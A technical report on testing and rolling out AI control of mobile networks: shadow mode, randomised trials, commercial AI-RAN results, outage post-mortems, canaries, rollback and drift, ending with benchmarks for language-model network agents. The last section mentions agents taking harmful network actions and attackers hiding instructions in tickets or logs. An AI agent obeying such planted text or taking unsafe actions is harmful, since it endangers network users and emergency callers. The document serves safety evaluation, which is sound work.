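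An app's agreement with the current rule is weak evidence that the app is safe. If the rule switches off the only cell that reaches a house behind a hill, an app that makes the same mistake will match the rule every night.

The operator can also check each proposal against its safety limits, but counting every unsafe proposal can overstate the danger. In live use, an app that would keep a cell asleep from 01:00 to 05:00 sends one command. In shadow mode the cell stays on, so the app repeats the proposal every 15 minutes and the operator records it 16 times. Counting the cells and nights with at least one unsafe proposal is a better measure of the danger.

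Delay is the third thing to measure, since live readings arrive late, out of order or not at all. However, the measurement covers only the time until the app makes its proposal, not the time the base station would take to carry out a command, because the app sends none.

### What shadow mode cannot measure

Suppose the app proposes at 01:00 to put cell A to sleep. If the app were in control, cell A's phones would move to cell B and raise its load from 50% to 65%, and the app's decision about cell C at 01:15 would be based on the higher load. In shadow mode, cell A stays on and cell B stays at 50%, so the app decides about cell C as if it had never made the first proposal. Shadow mode therefore doesn't reveal mistakes that build up over several decisions.

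When the current rule takes the same action as the app, the operator's records show the result. But these are mostly easy cases, such as an empty cell at three in the morning. The operator most needs evidence about cases where the rule and the app choose different actions, and for those it has only predictions.

Engineers can check some of these predictions in shadow mode. If the app's model predicts cell A's load 15 minutes ahead, they can compare the prediction with the measured load as long as the cell stays awake. They cannot check the prediction that cell B will reach 65% until cell A goes to sleep.

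### Four designs for a live trial

| Design | What the operator compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same cells before and after the app takes control | Other changes at the same time |
| Matched cells | Cells under the app's control and similar cells without it | Differences that nobody measured |
| Random assignment | Cells or districts that a random draw gives to the app or to the old rule | Effects on neighbouring cells |
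| Time blocks | The same district with the app on and off, in random order | Effects that last into the next block |

A before-and-after trial is easy to run, but its result can be misleading because other conditions may change at the same time. Suppose average throughput in a district rises from 50 megabits per second in July to 58 in August, after the app takes over. If throughput in similar cells without the app rose from 50 to 54 over the same weeks because many people were on holiday, the app probably added only 4 of the 8 megabits per second.

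That correction depends on the cells being similar. Engineers who choose the trial cells may prefer sites with new equipment or good backup coverage, where less can go wrong. Choosing cells at random prevents this, and with enough cells it also balances differences that nobody measured.

Time blocks suit the cell-sleep app because each night is a natural block and every cell wakes up before the next one. In a 28-night trial, the operator could pair each night of the first two weeks with the same weekday two weeks later and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the app. Each weekday would then appear equally often with and without the app. For a faster program, such as an xApp that steers phones between cells, the blocks could last an hour. The operator would discard data from the first few minutes of each block, when phones are still on the cells that the other controller chose.

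### How neighbouring cells distort the comparison

In statistics, interference means that a treatment given to one unit changes the result of another. Radio interference can be one of the causes.

Suppose the operator has many pairs of neighbouring cells and gives the app control of one cell in each pair, chosen at random. Under the old rule, every cell drops 10 calls a night. A cell the app controls drops 2 fewer, because it sleeps for part of the night and carries fewer calls. The other cell in the pair takes over its phones and drops 3 more.

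| Situation | Dropped calls in one cell | Dropped calls in its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule in both cells | 10 | 10 |
| App in one cell, old rule in its neighbour | 8 | 13 |
| App in both cells | 11 | 11 |

In the trial, cells with the app drop 8 calls and cells without it drop 13, so the app appears to cut dropped calls by 38%. If the operator then installs the app everywhere, each cell will drop 11 calls, 10% more than before. A longer trial with more pairs would make the 38% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

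The bias can also make the app look worse than it is. A sleeping cell doesn't interfere with its neighbours' signals, so phones in the comparison cells may get faster data.

Assigning whole districts to the app or the old rule puts most neighbours in the same group. The operator can leave cells along the borders out of the comparison, although staff should still watch them for harm. But 1,000 cells in 20 districts give the trial at most 20 independent units. Switching the app on and off across a whole district by time block avoids the same bias and needs only one district. This is probably the best design for the 20 cells in the cell-sleep canary, but 14 nights with the app would then need another 14 without it.

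### Puffer, a randomised trial of video streaming

The best public example of a randomised trial of learned network control comes from video streaming. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free Stanford University website that streams six American television channels. Puffer's server cuts the video into pieces about two seconds long and stores each piece in ten versions. An algorithm chooses which version of each piece to send. Playback stalls if the version is too large for the connection, and the picture is poor if it is too small.

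Puffer randomly assigned each viewing session to an algorithm and did not tell viewers which one, so their expectations could not affect how long they watched. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019. Its analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing, divided among five algorithms.

| Algorithm | How it works | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
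| Fugu | A neural network predicts sending times and a conventional controller chooses | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | A conventional controller plans several pieces ahead | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | A simple rule looks at how much video the viewer has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | A neural network, trained in simulation, chooses | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

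Only Fugu consistently did better than the simple rule on both measures, although Pensieve and MPC-HM had beaten it in earlier tests by their designers.

Chance had a large effect on these figures. Each algorithm had at least 2.5 years of viewing time, yet the 95% confidence intervals for time stalled extended 13% to 21% either side of the average, because only 4% of streams stalled and viewing times varied enormously. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a trial with a year of viewing per algorithm could not reliably detect a 20% reduction in stalling. Earlier studies had claimed gains of 10% to 15% from tests that lasted hours or days. Failed emergency calls are far rarer than stalled videos, so a trial may need to run much longer to measure safety than to measure speed.

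The harm was also concentrated on slow connections, which accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. An operator could expect a similar concentration in cells at the edge of its coverage.

Yan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the link emulator Mahimahi, using recordings of American home broadband, and the algorithms ranked in a different order. They also trained a version of Fugu entirely in the emulator and put it on the live site, where it did far worse than every other algorithm. Since the design was the same, the poor performance came from what it had learned in the emulator.

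In January 2020 the team retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer itself. Pensieve improved but remained significantly worse than both Fugu and the simple rule. As in any replay, the recorded connections did not react to Pensieve's choices. Fugu's training needs no replay, because its neural network only predicts how long a piece will take to arrive, and the server can check each prediction seconds later.

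Another follow-up tested for drift by comparing Fugu, which retrains every day, with frozen versions from February to May 2019, some up to 11 months out of date. Daily retraining brought no measurable benefit. This gives operators a reason to freeze a model during a trial, although Yan and colleagues warn that an old model could still perform poorly for users on an unfamiliar network.

Small effects can be hard to detect even in very large trials. Yan and colleagues cite a 2019 study at Facebook of an algorithm similar to Pensieve. The study covered 30 million streams and found no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

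Puffer has limits as a model for mobile networks. It used one server and volunteer viewers, and a stalled video harms nobody. Random assignment by session worked well because one viewer's stream usually has little effect on another's. Phones in the same cell compete for spectrum, so a mobile operator that randomized by session would run into the interference described above.

### Recent trials on commercial networks

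Mobile operators have run much larger trials than Puffer but have published much less about them. Samsung and the Japanese operator KDDI tested software that uses a model's predictions to recommend settings for each cell. According to Advanced Television's *Samsung, KDDI validate AI-powered RAN optimisation on live 5G SA* (2026), the trial began in late 2025, lasted several months and covered hundreds of cells in and around Tokyo. Download throughput at peak hours rose by 31% on average, and by up to 52% in dense urban areas.

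These are large gains, but the companies do not explain what they compared. They also trained the model on conditions in the trial area, so the result does not show how well it would work in a new city. KDDI's network chief called tuning cells individually a long-standing challenge for the industry. If many of the cells had the same settings before the trial, careful tuning by any method might have produced part of the gain.

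SoftBank and Ericsson tested AI software at Expo 2025 in Osaka that checks the distribution of users every minute and reshapes the beams of outdoor base stations when crowds move. The companies reported that throughput during rapid changes in traffic rose from 76.9 to 95.5 megabits per second, or 24%, according to RCR Wireless News' *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* (2026). Crowds at an exhibition differ from day to day, so the figure would be more informative if readers knew whether the two speeds came from similar days.

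T-Mobile has tested two of Ericsson's AI functions in the United States, including a scheduler with a neural network that predicts radio conditions. Ericsson (2026) reported that the scheduler raised spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum, by close to 10% compared with rule-based methods, and download throughput by up to 15%. The 15% is the best result, and the average is unknown. The trials began in the spring of 2025 and spread to Los Angeles, New York, New Jersey and Salt Lake City, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*. Ericsson also reported that the wider results matched those from the first few areas, which is useful evidence that the gains generalise, though it comes from the company that sells the software.

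The other function steers radio beams. In October 2026 T-Mobile published results from New York City, where user throughput at peak hours rose by 16% and spectral efficiency by 12%. TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* notes that T-Mobile did not give the number of sites when a reporter asked. Without that number, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the gain might be due to chance.

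China Mobile's trial is the largest and best documented. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases. Phase 1 ran throughout 2024 on 5,000 base stations in 31 Chinese cities, phase 2 extends the tests to 475,000, and phase 3 is meant to cover the whole country. The published results come from phase 1.

One part of phase 1 tested a way of saving energy similar to the cell-sleep app's. AI in the management system adjusted the sleep thresholds using 15-minute data, which saved 26.6% of the energy. A second version saved 34.16%. It also recognised traffic that could wait, such as some downloads, and sent it in batches so that the radio could sleep longer.

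Both percentages are measured against a network with no energy saving. China Mobile's conventional methods already saved about 21.3%, so AI added 5.3 percentage points in the first version and 12.9 in the second. Compared with those conventional methods, the network used about 7% less energy with the first version and 16% less with the second. Li and colleagues rightly published both baselines, since the larger numbers alone would have been misleading.

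Another part of phase 1 gave priority to selected users and applications. The average radio delay fell from 43 to 32 milliseconds for short videos and from 18.5 to 14.5 milliseconds for scanning QR codes. The test locations included hospital complexes, and the load ranged up to 70% of capacity, below the overload that a large accident can cause. Li and colleagues give no separate delay figures for users without priority. Those users may have waited longer as a result, which would be interference within a single cell.

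### The call in Bellevue

On 21 October 2026, Nokia announced what it called the world's first AI-RAN call at a commercial cell site, according to Observer's *Nokia CEO Justin Hotard Takes His Nvidia-Backed Network Pitch to VodafoneThree* (2026). AI-RAN here means that the base station's software runs on processors that can also run AI models. The call went through a site in Bellevue, Washington, on T-Mobile's live network. It used Nokia's radio and software, a server built on an Nvidia platform, and an ordinary smartphone.

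The call showed that these parts work together outside a laboratory, which is an engineering achievement. But as TechRadar points out, the companies published no figures for the AI's effect on speed, delay or efficiency. One successful call is also weak evidence of reliability, because by the method used for test calls in the last section, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The most specific performance figure for the Nokia and Nvidia platform is still Deutsche Telekom's laboratory gain of 10 to 15%.

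Better evidence may come from the British operator VodafoneThree, which plans to test the same platform in a laboratory and then at selected sites. It will compare capacity, reliability and spectral efficiency with its existing network, according to TelecomTV's *VodafoneThree preps AI-RAN trials with Nokia, Nvidia* (2026). If the reliability results include failed connections and VodafoneThree publishes them, this trial would be more useful for assessing safety than most.

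### What the trials show about safety

The published accounts of the Samsung, SoftBank, Ericsson and China Mobile trials, and TechRadar's account of the New York results, contain no dropped-call rates, emergency-call success rates, rollback counts or stopping rules. This doesn't mean that calls failed. Operators routinely count dropped calls, and China Mobile's fault-diagnosis software used records of failed handovers between cells during the trial. The figures therefore almost certainly exist, but outsiders cannot use them.

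Higher throughput can help emergency callers, because a cell with spare capacity is less likely to refuse a call. But an average gain is a poor measure of the worst cell's performance. If 99 of 100 equally busy cells each gained 32.3% and the other lost all service, the average gain would still be about 31%.

T-Mobile has published one result that relates more closely to safety. When a cell site fails, its AutoPilot software works out how nearby sites should adjust to close the gap in coverage. T-Mobile (2026) reported that in recent testing the software cut the time these adjustments take by about half, and the company is now expanding it nationwide. Faster adjustment is valuable after a storm, but the figure measures only speed. Test calls from inside the gap would show whether the adjustments restore coverage.

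A stopping rule, which states in advance which result ends the trial, would be the easiest of the missing items to add. Without a written stopping rule, staff who want the trial to succeed can explain away any bad result. For the cell-sleep canary, one failed test call is enough to end the trial. For dropped calls, the operator can set a limit from its records. If a district normally drops 100 calls a night and the drops are independent, the total will exceed 130 by chance on fewer than one night in 300. The operator could restore the old rule whenever the total passes 130 and look for the cause afterwards. Real drops tend to come in clusters, so the limit may need to be somewhat higher.

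An operator should stop a trial and restore the old rule on weak evidence of harm, since doing so only uses a little more electricity. But it should not stop early because the results look good. Early results vary widely, and stopping when they look best will exaggerate the gain.

### Why operators are cautious and say little

Much of the publicly expressed caution is about cost. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, told Fierce Network that field trials would help the company gauge the total cost of ownership. Asked about Nokia's forecasts of higher efficiency, he replied that "the proof is going to be in the pudding." TelecomTV also doubts that Nvidia's processors would earn back their cost at every base station. About 20 operators are working with Nokia and Nvidia on the technology, but Observer reports that Nokia has yet to secure an order from them.

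Cost gives operators a reason to go slowly, which also helps safety, but it does not lead them to look for the rarest failures and the locations where the system performs worst, as a safety trial must. A trial designed to decide whether to buy equipment instead needs accurate averages for speed and energy.

The operators have not explained why they publish so little, though some reasons are easy to guess. T-Mobile is testing equipment from both Ericsson and Nokia, and detailed results would show each supplier how it compares with the other. Figures for failed calls could also draw attention from regulators and lawyers, and rivals could use them in advertisements. A list of trial sites might help vandals, and records of individual calls would compromise customers' privacy.

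Only the last two are good reasons to withhold information from the public, and neither requires withholding all of it. Puffer's team removed viewers' IP addresses and published the rest of its data every week. An operator could similarly publish the number of cells, the method of comparison and the rate of failed calls in each district without naming a site or a customer.

Targets should also be public before a trial starts, because a company that chooses which figures to release after seeing them can make almost any trial look like a success. De Looper (2026), in *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end*, reported that T-Mobile has promised to reveal another AI-RAN test before the end of 2026 but has given no supplier, frequency band or target.

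## Gradual rollout and the evidence from outages

A successful field trial covers a few cells for a few weeks. The operator then has to decide how quickly to extend the app to the rest of the network and when to take back control. Operators publish little about successful rollouts, but investigators have examined several network changes that went badly.

### Four outages after planned changes

Four outages between 2022 and 2025 followed planned changes to working networks. The best account of the Rogers outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator. The best account of the AT&T Mobility outage is the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, investigated its own outage. Kerry Schott led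 an independent review of the Optus outage, and Surfing Complexity quotes the review at length.

| Outage | Change | Missing test or gate | Spread | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter on routing data | Laboratory test | All of Canada, within minutes | Over 12 million customers lost service, some for 26 hours | Overload limits on routers, a new risk rating, more laboratory tests |
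| AT&T Mobility, February 2024 | An employee added a wrongly configured network element | Peer review; adequate tests before and after installation | The whole United States, in three minutes | 92 million blocked voice calls; over 25,000 blocked emergency calls | Missing controls added; no maintenance without confirmed peer review |
| Optus, September 2025 | An engineer isolated a firewall without rerouting its traffic | Proper impact assessment; a check on emergency calls by region | Several states | About 450 failed emergency calls | A longer emergency-call timer; tests of how phones behave |
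| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A new database permission put duplicate entries in a data file | A check of the file before it went to every machine | Cloudflare's whole network, within minutes | Errors on many websites for about three hours | Planned: stricter checks on internal files, more off switches |

Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about 75% of just over 600 calls failed during the Optus outage. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* links the outage to two deaths.

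Only the Cloudflare outage involved AI. Its bot detector uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a program, and the data file lists the request features the model uses. The software on each machine had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. The fault lay in the data file and how the software handled it, rather than in the model's ability to judge good data.

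Investigators traced the other three outages to configuration, procedures and review, not AI. Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of changes, but Xona Partners does not describe it as machine learning.

These outages are still relevant to staged testing because a cell-sleep app depends on the same kinds of routers, firewalls and data files, and its updates go through the same kinds of approval. They show how a small change can spread and why recovery can be slow. But they can't be used to estimate how often an AI system's own decisions harm live networks, or to judge whether the usual tests would catch such decisions.

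### Choosing the canary

A canary needs to be limited in its effects as well as its size. AT&T changed a single network element, but other equipment passed the error on, and an automatic protection system then disconnected every phone from voice and 5G data. A canary of 20 cells could have similarly widespread effects if the new app writes to a database that every controller uses.

Cloudflare rolled out its database permission change gradually, but each file the database produced went to the whole network, so the gradual rollout did not contain the fault. Before a canary starts, engineers should list everything its cells share with other cells, and either separate those parts or test them.

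The canary should also include the kinds of equipment and places found in the rest of the network. If 2% of base stations have an old radio unit that mishandles wake-up commands, 20 cells chosen at random have a 67% chance of including none of them:

(1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If one type of cell makes up about 2% of a network, an operator would need to pick about 150 cells at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of that type. It is easier to group the cells by equipment, landscape and supplier, and pick a few at random from each group.

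The first group of cells should be in places where another operator's network can carry emergency calls if the app fails. Places without that backup, such as a house behind a hill, should come later, with staff on site to place test calls and restore the cell if needed. Leaving these places out of the canary would make it safer for callers, but the app would then be tested there for the first time during the full rollout.

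### Waiting time and the decision to stop

The AT&T outage began three minutes after the change, and the core of Rogers' network began to fail within two minutes. A canary would quickly reveal faults like these, provided its failure could not spread to the rest of the network. Other faults appear only under certain conditions. If a neighbouring cell fails on one night in 30, a 14-night canary has only a 38% chance of including such a night. The operator would need about 90 nights for a 95% chance. It can save most of that time by deliberately switching off a neighbouring cell at a quiet hour, with staff ready to restore it.

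Waiting during a rollout does not help if nobody measures the right thing. Optus upgraded its firewalls one at a time, which probably limited the area affected, but the regional failure did not show up in its national count of emergency calls. Engineers who checked the network after the upgrade did not notice that more calls were failing. Over almost 14 hours, an average of about 32 calls failed each hour. The upgrade took place soon after midnight, when few people call, so a rollback within the first hour would probably have prevented more than nine in ten of the failed calls.

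Nokia's engineers, who were carrying out the upgrade for Optus, received an alarm but assumed it was a false one caused by the work. Optus's engineers also received an alarm and asked Nokia whether it was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. Schott called this astounding, but Surfing Complexity replies that alarms during maintenance are often ambiguous. I think this ambiguity is the best argument for a written stopping rule. If any unexplained alarm in the canary area triggers a rollback, engineers do not have to interpret it while callers wait.

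The rule also has to work when a fault comes and goes. Cloudflare's database produced a new file every five minutes. At first, only some of the database's machines had the new permission, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers initially suspected an attack. A rule that required 15 minutes of continuous errors might not have stopped the change, because each good file would have restarted the count. Counting the bad minutes in the last hour would avoid these restarts. Missing measurements should also count as bad minutes.

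### Widening the rollout

After the canary, the operator extends the app to more cells in steps. Suppose the operator's network has 10,000 cells, and the app has a fault that affects one in 1,000.

| Cells under the app's control | Average number of cells with the fault | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

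The canary would almost certainly miss this fault. The operator would most likely first see it at 500 or 2,500 cells, after several good results, when staff may be paying less attention. Monitoring therefore has to be as strict at the later steps as in the canary. With 14 nights at each of the first four steps, the app would take eight weeks to reach the whole network.

The Rogers outage shows the risk of relaxing checks because earlier phases succeeded. Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and initially rated the risk as high. Its algorithm lowered the rating as phases succeeded. By the sixth phase it was low, so staff did not need a laboratory test or senior approval. In that phase they deleted the filter, and a flood of routing data overwhelmed the core routers.

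Five successes are weak evidence even if every phase carries the same risk. By the method used earlier for test calls, they rule out only failure rates above 45%. The phases also involved different changes, so success in one showed little about the next. Optus had completed 15 of 18 firewall upgrades before the failure, which would rule out only rates above 18% if they all carried the same risk. But engineers had not isolated the firewall in the six earlier upgrades of the same type. On the sixteenth upgrade, the engineer isolated it as a precaution, using a procedure that did not reroute the traffic first.

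Earlier success can justify a shorter test if the change, equipment and procedure are the same. Otherwise, the risk rating should depend on the worst outcome the new step could cause. Rogers has since replaced its risk-rating algorithm, and Xona Partners conclude that the new one would have rated the filter change as high risk. They add that it is complex and has yet to be proven in use. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), Rogers' measures have addressed the cause of the outage.

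### Rollback and how to test it

An automatic rollback restores the old version without waiting for a person to decide. It can be triggered by a measurement that crosses a limit, such as a failed test call, or by loss of contact. Xona Partners describe a router setting that restores the old configuration if an engineer loses access before confirming the new one. Rogers had not turned this setting on, but it is unclear whether it would have helped with the routers that caused the flood.

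A similar arrangement would suit the cell-sleep app. Each base station could keep a copy of the old sleep rule and return to it unless the controller renewed the app's permission every ten minutes. The rollback would then work even if the link to the controller failed.

Rogers' engineers lost that kind of link because they managed their equipment through the same network that had crashed, so they had to travel to the sites. Many of them relied on Rogers phones, and the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators so that they could talk to each other. They could not initially read the failed routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to decide which to reverse. An operator should therefore allow no other changes in the canary area while a test is running.

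Reversing a change may not restore service immediately. AT&T removed its faulty element in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because every phone tried to register again at once. A registration system that can accept 5,000 phones a second would need almost seven hours to register 125 million, even if no phone had to try twice. Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021 and reconnected its customers gradually.

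These delays are a good reason to test the rollback separately at each size. Waking 20 cells at once adds little load to the core network, but waking 2,500 might overload it. In a rehearsal, staff can cut the controller's link and measure how long the old rule takes to regain control of every cell. They should then place test calls and check that the old version can read current data. If the new version has changed the format of the coverage map, the old version may start normally but ignore part of the map.

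### When an active tower prevents an emergency call

In three of the outages, some phones stayed with a network that could not complete their emergency calls. Rogers' radio towers kept transmitting after the core failed, so many phones did not switch to another operator. AT&T customers could reach the emergency number only if their phones connected to another operator's tower. TelSoc's *News and Events* quotes Schott's concern that a similar problem at Optus may affect the whole industry. Optus has begun to study how phones behave in this situation, starting with Apple and Samsung models.

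The cell-sleep app therefore cannot always wake a cell safely. A cell that transmits without a working link to the core may keep a phone from switching to another network that could serve it. The rollback should therefore check that each cell can carry an emergency call. If a cell cannot, and another operator covers the area, the cell should stop transmitting until engineers repair it. Switching the cell off does not help if no other operator covers the area.

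### Measuring drift

After full rollout, the operator has to watch for drift away from the conditions in which it tested the app. One simple measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether new loan applicants resemble those in their old data. It divides a measurement into bands and compares the share in each:

D = Σᵢ (nᵢ − tᵢ) × ln(nᵢ/tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the share of readings in band i during the tests and nᵢ is the share now. If the shares have not changed, D is zero. The example uses the load on each cell at 3 a.m.

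| Load | Share during tests | Share now | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| 10% to 30% | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 30% to 60% | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Over 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.107 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value of D above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a large change. These limits are not specific to emergency calls. An operator can set better ones by calculating D for pairs of ordinary weeks in its own records, then looking for values well outside the range those pairs produce.

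A national figure can hide a large local change. If 100 of the 10,000 cells go from almost idle to very busy because a new night market opens, and the rest stay as they were during the tests, D is only about 0.002. The operator should therefore calculate D for each district, and for single cells with enough readings.

The app also changes the data. When it puts a cell to sleep, that cell carries no load and its neighbours carry more, so a comparison with records from before the rollout would show drift on the first night. The canary's records are a better baseline because they already include this effect.

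D measures changes in the inputs, but the right decision can change while the inputs stay the same. If a new warehouse blocks the signal between a house and its coverage cell, switching off the other cell is no longer safe, even though the load at three in the morning may not have changed. Regular test calls and phones' reports of neighbouring signals are more likely than D to reveal the problem.

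Engineers should investigate a drift alarm before deciding whether to retrain the model. Daily retraining brought no measurable benefit in the Puffer trial, and a retrained model would have to pass the gates again. The affected district can run on the old sleep rule until engineers understand the change.

### Which changes send an app back

As explained earlier, a retrained model goes back to component tests. Many other changes don't alter the model, and the table suggests which test stage the cell-sleep app should return to after each one.

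| Change | Earliest stage to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sleep threshold moves within its tested range | Canary | The new setting may affect live neighbours differently |
| A sleep threshold moves outside that range | Simulation | No earlier result covers the new value |
| A data file has a new source or format | Component tests | The app may mishandle missing, duplicate or oversized entries |
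| A base station receives new software | Simulation, on an emulator with that software | Commands may take effect later or not at all |
| Drift appears in one district | Digital twin, for that district | The old replay no longer represents it |

Routine data updates need a faster check than a two-week canary. Cloudflare refreshes its feature file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, so a two-week delay would make the bot detector useless. The bad file crashed the newer software on loading, so a one-minute test of each new file on a few isolated machines would probably have caught the fault. For the cell-sleep app, a program could reject any new coverage map whose size differs too much from the last one's, and keep using the old map.

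When engineers change a network setting to fix emergency calls on one phone model, they need to test the change with other models too. Optus had reduced an emergency-call timer from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other Australian operators may use 150 to 600 seconds. Schott found that the timer was the only significant difference in how Optus's network handled emergency calls, and Optus has since restored the 600-second setting. The evidence does not establish how many calls failed because of the shorter timer.

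### What Level 4 validation covers

Outside organizations have assessed the automation some operators already use. TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, grades autonomy from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) and its supplier Ericsson received a Level 4 validation for 5G service assurance in October 2025, and later received another for handling faults in the radio network. According to Voice&Data, DNB was one of six operators worldwide with two "partial" Level 4 validations as of October 2026.

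The fault-handling system uses AI agents, supervised by humans, to detect a fault, find its cause and choose a repair. The validation covers equipment, communications and environmental faults, which are three of the five categories that TM Forum assesses. DNB says these three make up 98% of its everyday incidents.

That 98% is the share of incidents in the validated categories, not the share that the system repairs correctly. It also counts every incident equally. In a network with 10,000 incidents a year, 200 would fall outside the three categories, and one of those could do more harm than all the other incidents combined. If TM Forum uses the telecom industry's standard alarm types, the two missing categories are processing errors, which include software faults, and poor quality of service. A wrong configuration like those at Rogers and AT&T is closer to a processing error than to a hardware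 fault.

The validation is useful evidence that the automation exists and someone outside the two companies has examined it. But the published account does not describe the test method or give the number of faults tested, the share of wrong repairs or the effect on emergency calls, so an operator should not treat a Level 4 label as a safety bound. Before relying on the label, the operator could ask DNB how often staff had to reverse a repair.

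### What outage reports leave out

All four outages involved a missing or inadequate test, but this is weaker evidence for staged testing than it seems. After an outage, investigators can usually describe a test that would have caught the fault. To judge whether staged testing prevents outages, they also need to know how often companies skip the same test without harm.

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 changes a year and has four outages, two after tested changes and two after untested ones. If it tested 900 changes, the outage rate was about 0.2% with testing and 2% without. If it tested only 500, the rate was 0.4% in both groups, and testing made no visible difference. The outage reports would be identical in both cases. Even the full figures could be misleading, because operators tend to test the riskiest changes most.

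Hindsight also affects how the reports assign blame. Schott listed ten mistakes and blamed them on a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly followed the chosen procedure, which three reviewers had approved, so it is more useful to ask why the procedure looked right to all of them. If this objection is correct, a fourth reviewer would probably help less than a test call from each region after the change.

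Small failures and near misses rarely become public. American operators must report a wireless outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes of calling, which is equivalent to 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. Other grounds for reporting include a threat to an emergency call centre. But a sleeping cell that leaves 50 people without service for eight hours comes to only 24,000 user-minutes. The FCC also presumes that the reports it receives are confidential. Canada published Xona Partners' report with many passages removed, including the share of emergency calls that connected.

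Companies also have a legal reason to say little, because an admission might expose them to penalties. In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to court over the September outage, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions, with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 for each (ACMA, 2026). The court has yet to decide the case.

The Australian government ordered new rules that require telecom companies to keep public registers of their outages, with a deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the Triple Zero Custodian (2026). The registers would help researchers count outages, but researchers also need the total number of changes and the number that a canary or an earlier gate stopped.

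## Testing language-model agents that operate networks

Operators have begun trying language-model agents for some of the work that went wrong at Rogers and Optus, such as changing configurations and interpreting alarms. Such an agent reads alarms, tickets and measurements, reasons about them in text, and issues commands through the tools that engineers use. It can go through the same gates as the cell-sleep app but needs different tests.

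### How an agent differs from a network app

An agent with access to a router's command line can write any command the router accepts, so testers cannot list its possible actions in advance. By contrast, the cell-sleep app can only switch cells off or on, and even LMTE, the language-model traffic router that LENS searched, can only divide traffic among known paths.

Testers cannot label each command safe or unsafe, because its effect depends on the state of the network. Restarting a link's software may repair a broken link but will interrupt a working one. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) makes this point. The study ran ten agents on simulated network faults and replayed the network to score each action. About half of the actions only inspected the network. Agents that repaired fewer faults took harmful actions more often.

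Agents also act many times in a row, and each action can have side effects (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*). If 1% of an agent's changes are harmful and the errors are independent, a repair that takes ten changes has almost a 10% chance of including at least one harmful change. An early mistake can also alter the measurements the agent uses for later decisions.

An agent reads text that other people wrote, so a customer's choice of words may affect the agent's diagnosis, and an attacker may hide instructions in a ticket or a log. Testers therefore have to vary this text as well as the network fault.

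### Benchmarks on faults and configuration

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. NetConfEval, for example, has 3,200 tasks on turning an operator's requirements into network settings, and *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 100% on it. Such a score is evidence that a model knows the right settings. But a fixed set of questions cannot show whether an agent notices that its command had the wrong effect, and the model may have seen the questions during training.

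NetArena generates new tasks and runs the agent's commands on emulated networks and services. Its 9,250 tasks cover data-centre planning, routing faults and access rules between programs. The best agent solved fewer than 60% of them. A summary table gives a safety rate of 35%, which suggests that about two-thirds of runs broke a safety rule at some step. These figures are rough because the paper gives different averages for correctness in different places. The models tested were released in 2024.

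The size of the test still matters. If an agent passes half of 150 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends eight percentage points either side of the result, compared with about two points for 2,000 tasks. Two of the agents looked about equally safe on 150 tasks, but on 2,000 one was clearly less safe than the other.

Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, present NIKA, a set of 640 incidents on emulated networks. They ran three models on 150 of these incidents. The best, GPT-5, detected a problem in 89.0% of incidents, located it in 68.7% and identified the root cause in 55.3%. Detection changed little when the networks grew from around 11 devices to 101, but locating the fault became harder. The agent also tended to give vague explanations, such as temporary congestion, when the measurements pointed to a deeper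 cause.

Every incident in NIKA contains a fault, so an agent that always reported one would score 100% on detection. NIKA also does not test whether an agent's repair would be safe, because it scores only the diagnosis.

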